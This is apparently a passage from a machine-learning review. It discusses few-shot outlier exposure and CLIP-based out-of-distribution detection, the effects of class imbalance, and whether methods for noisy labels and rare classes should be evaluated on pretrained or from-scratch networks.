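Fort and colleagues tested a version that needs only a few examples. They took the features of a pretrained Vision Transformer combined with a ResNet-50 and trained a linear classifier on them, with K familiar classes and O unfamiliar ones. They repeated the unfamiliar examples so that the classes were roughly equal in size. The score for a new image is the total probability of the familiar classes:

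score(x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over the K familiar classes.

The table gives the AUROC for separating CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

| Examples per unfamiliar class | Pretrained only | Pretrained and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.7% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 95.7% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 97.7% | 99.7% |

Without any examples, the fine-tuned network had reached 96.2% with the Mahalanobis distance. Ten images per class, or 100 in total, removed most of the remaining error. On the genomics benchmark, where the detector must recognise DNA from bacteria discovered after those in the training data, exposure raised the AUROC from about 77% to 88%.

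The gains add up, but the task became easier because the examples came from the same classes that the detector later had to reject. This setup is realistic for a team that keeps retraining its model on each kind of unfamiliar input it finds, but the results are weak evidence of how well the detector would reject a bacterium nobody has seen before. A stricter test would give the detector examples from some unfamiliar classes and measure how well it rejects others.

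Fort and colleagues argue that pretrained Transformers suit this method particularly well because their features already form clear clusters. This is plausible, since a linear classifier can separate clear clusters with very few examples. However, their main experiments do not include a network trained from scratch with the same exposure, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on pretraining.

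With CLIP, the names of outlier classes can replace example images. Adding the names of CIFAR-10's ten classes to those of CIFAR-100 raised the AUROC from 69.5% to 94.7% without fine-tuning. Here too, the detector received information about the actual outlier classes in advance, which also made detection much easier in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests.

Class imbalance also makes unfamiliar images harder to detect, because a network may have low confidence both in them and in familiar images of rare classes. A single confidence threshold can then reject many images of rare classes. Shi and colleagues' results suggest that full fine-tuning would make this worse for distance-based detectors, because it moves the features of test images from rare classes away from those of the training images. Logit adjustment might reduce these false alarms by raising the scores of rare classes, but it could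 also raise confidence in unfamiliar images that resemble those classes. An average AUROC would hide this trade-off unless researchers also reported how often the detector rejects images of each class.

### Whether to test new methods on pretrained networks

Hendrycks and colleagues advised researchers to evaluate new methods on pretrained networks, since otherwise they might develop methods that do not work well in practice. Later results support this, because pretraining can change which method is best. On CIFAR-10 with 80% noise, early-learning regularisation beat Crust by 36 points when both were trained from scratch, but the two were practically tied after SimCLR pretraining. In Ghosh and Lan's comparison with 90% random noise, MWNet did worse than ordinary training when both started from scratch (25.8% vs 42.7%) but better when both followed SimCLR pretraining (90.2% vs 82.9%). The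 from-scratch networks had different architectures, but the reversal is still large enough to take seriously.

Testing only on pretrained networks, however, can make a method look redundant because the pretraining data already covered the target classes. Ghosh and Lan note that ImageNet and CIFAR overlap considerably, whereas only two of Clothing-1M's 14 classes appear in ImageNet. A method that adds nothing on CIFAR could still help with medical scans. Comparing methods on networks trained from scratch also keeps the amount of data equal, and it remains relevant where no suitable pretrained network exists.

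Researchers have followed the advice unevenly. In work on noisy labels, methods compared on CIFAR were still usually trained from random weights in 2021 and 2022, while methods tested on Clothing-1M commonly started from ImageNet weights. Researchers working on rare classes have followed the advice more closely. Shi and colleagues' 2025 comparison lists methods trained from scratch separately from methods that fine-tune large pretrained models. On ImageNet-LT, methods trained from scratch reach 47.3% to 60.9% accuracy, and those that start from CLIP reach 73.2% to 78.3%. Much of that gap comes from larger networks and CLIP's very large pretraining set, but some of it remains with a smaller network. CLIP's version of ResNet-50 reached 65.9% after lightweight fine-tuning, compared with 57.4% for the best ResNet-50 trained from scratch.

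Labels in such comparisons can be misleading. For Places-LT, the methods that Shi and colleagues group under "training from scratch" start from ImageNet weights, as indicated in the heading. A useful benchmark would list the starting weights for every entry and test each method from both random and pretrained weights, tuning the learning rate and training length separately for each combination.
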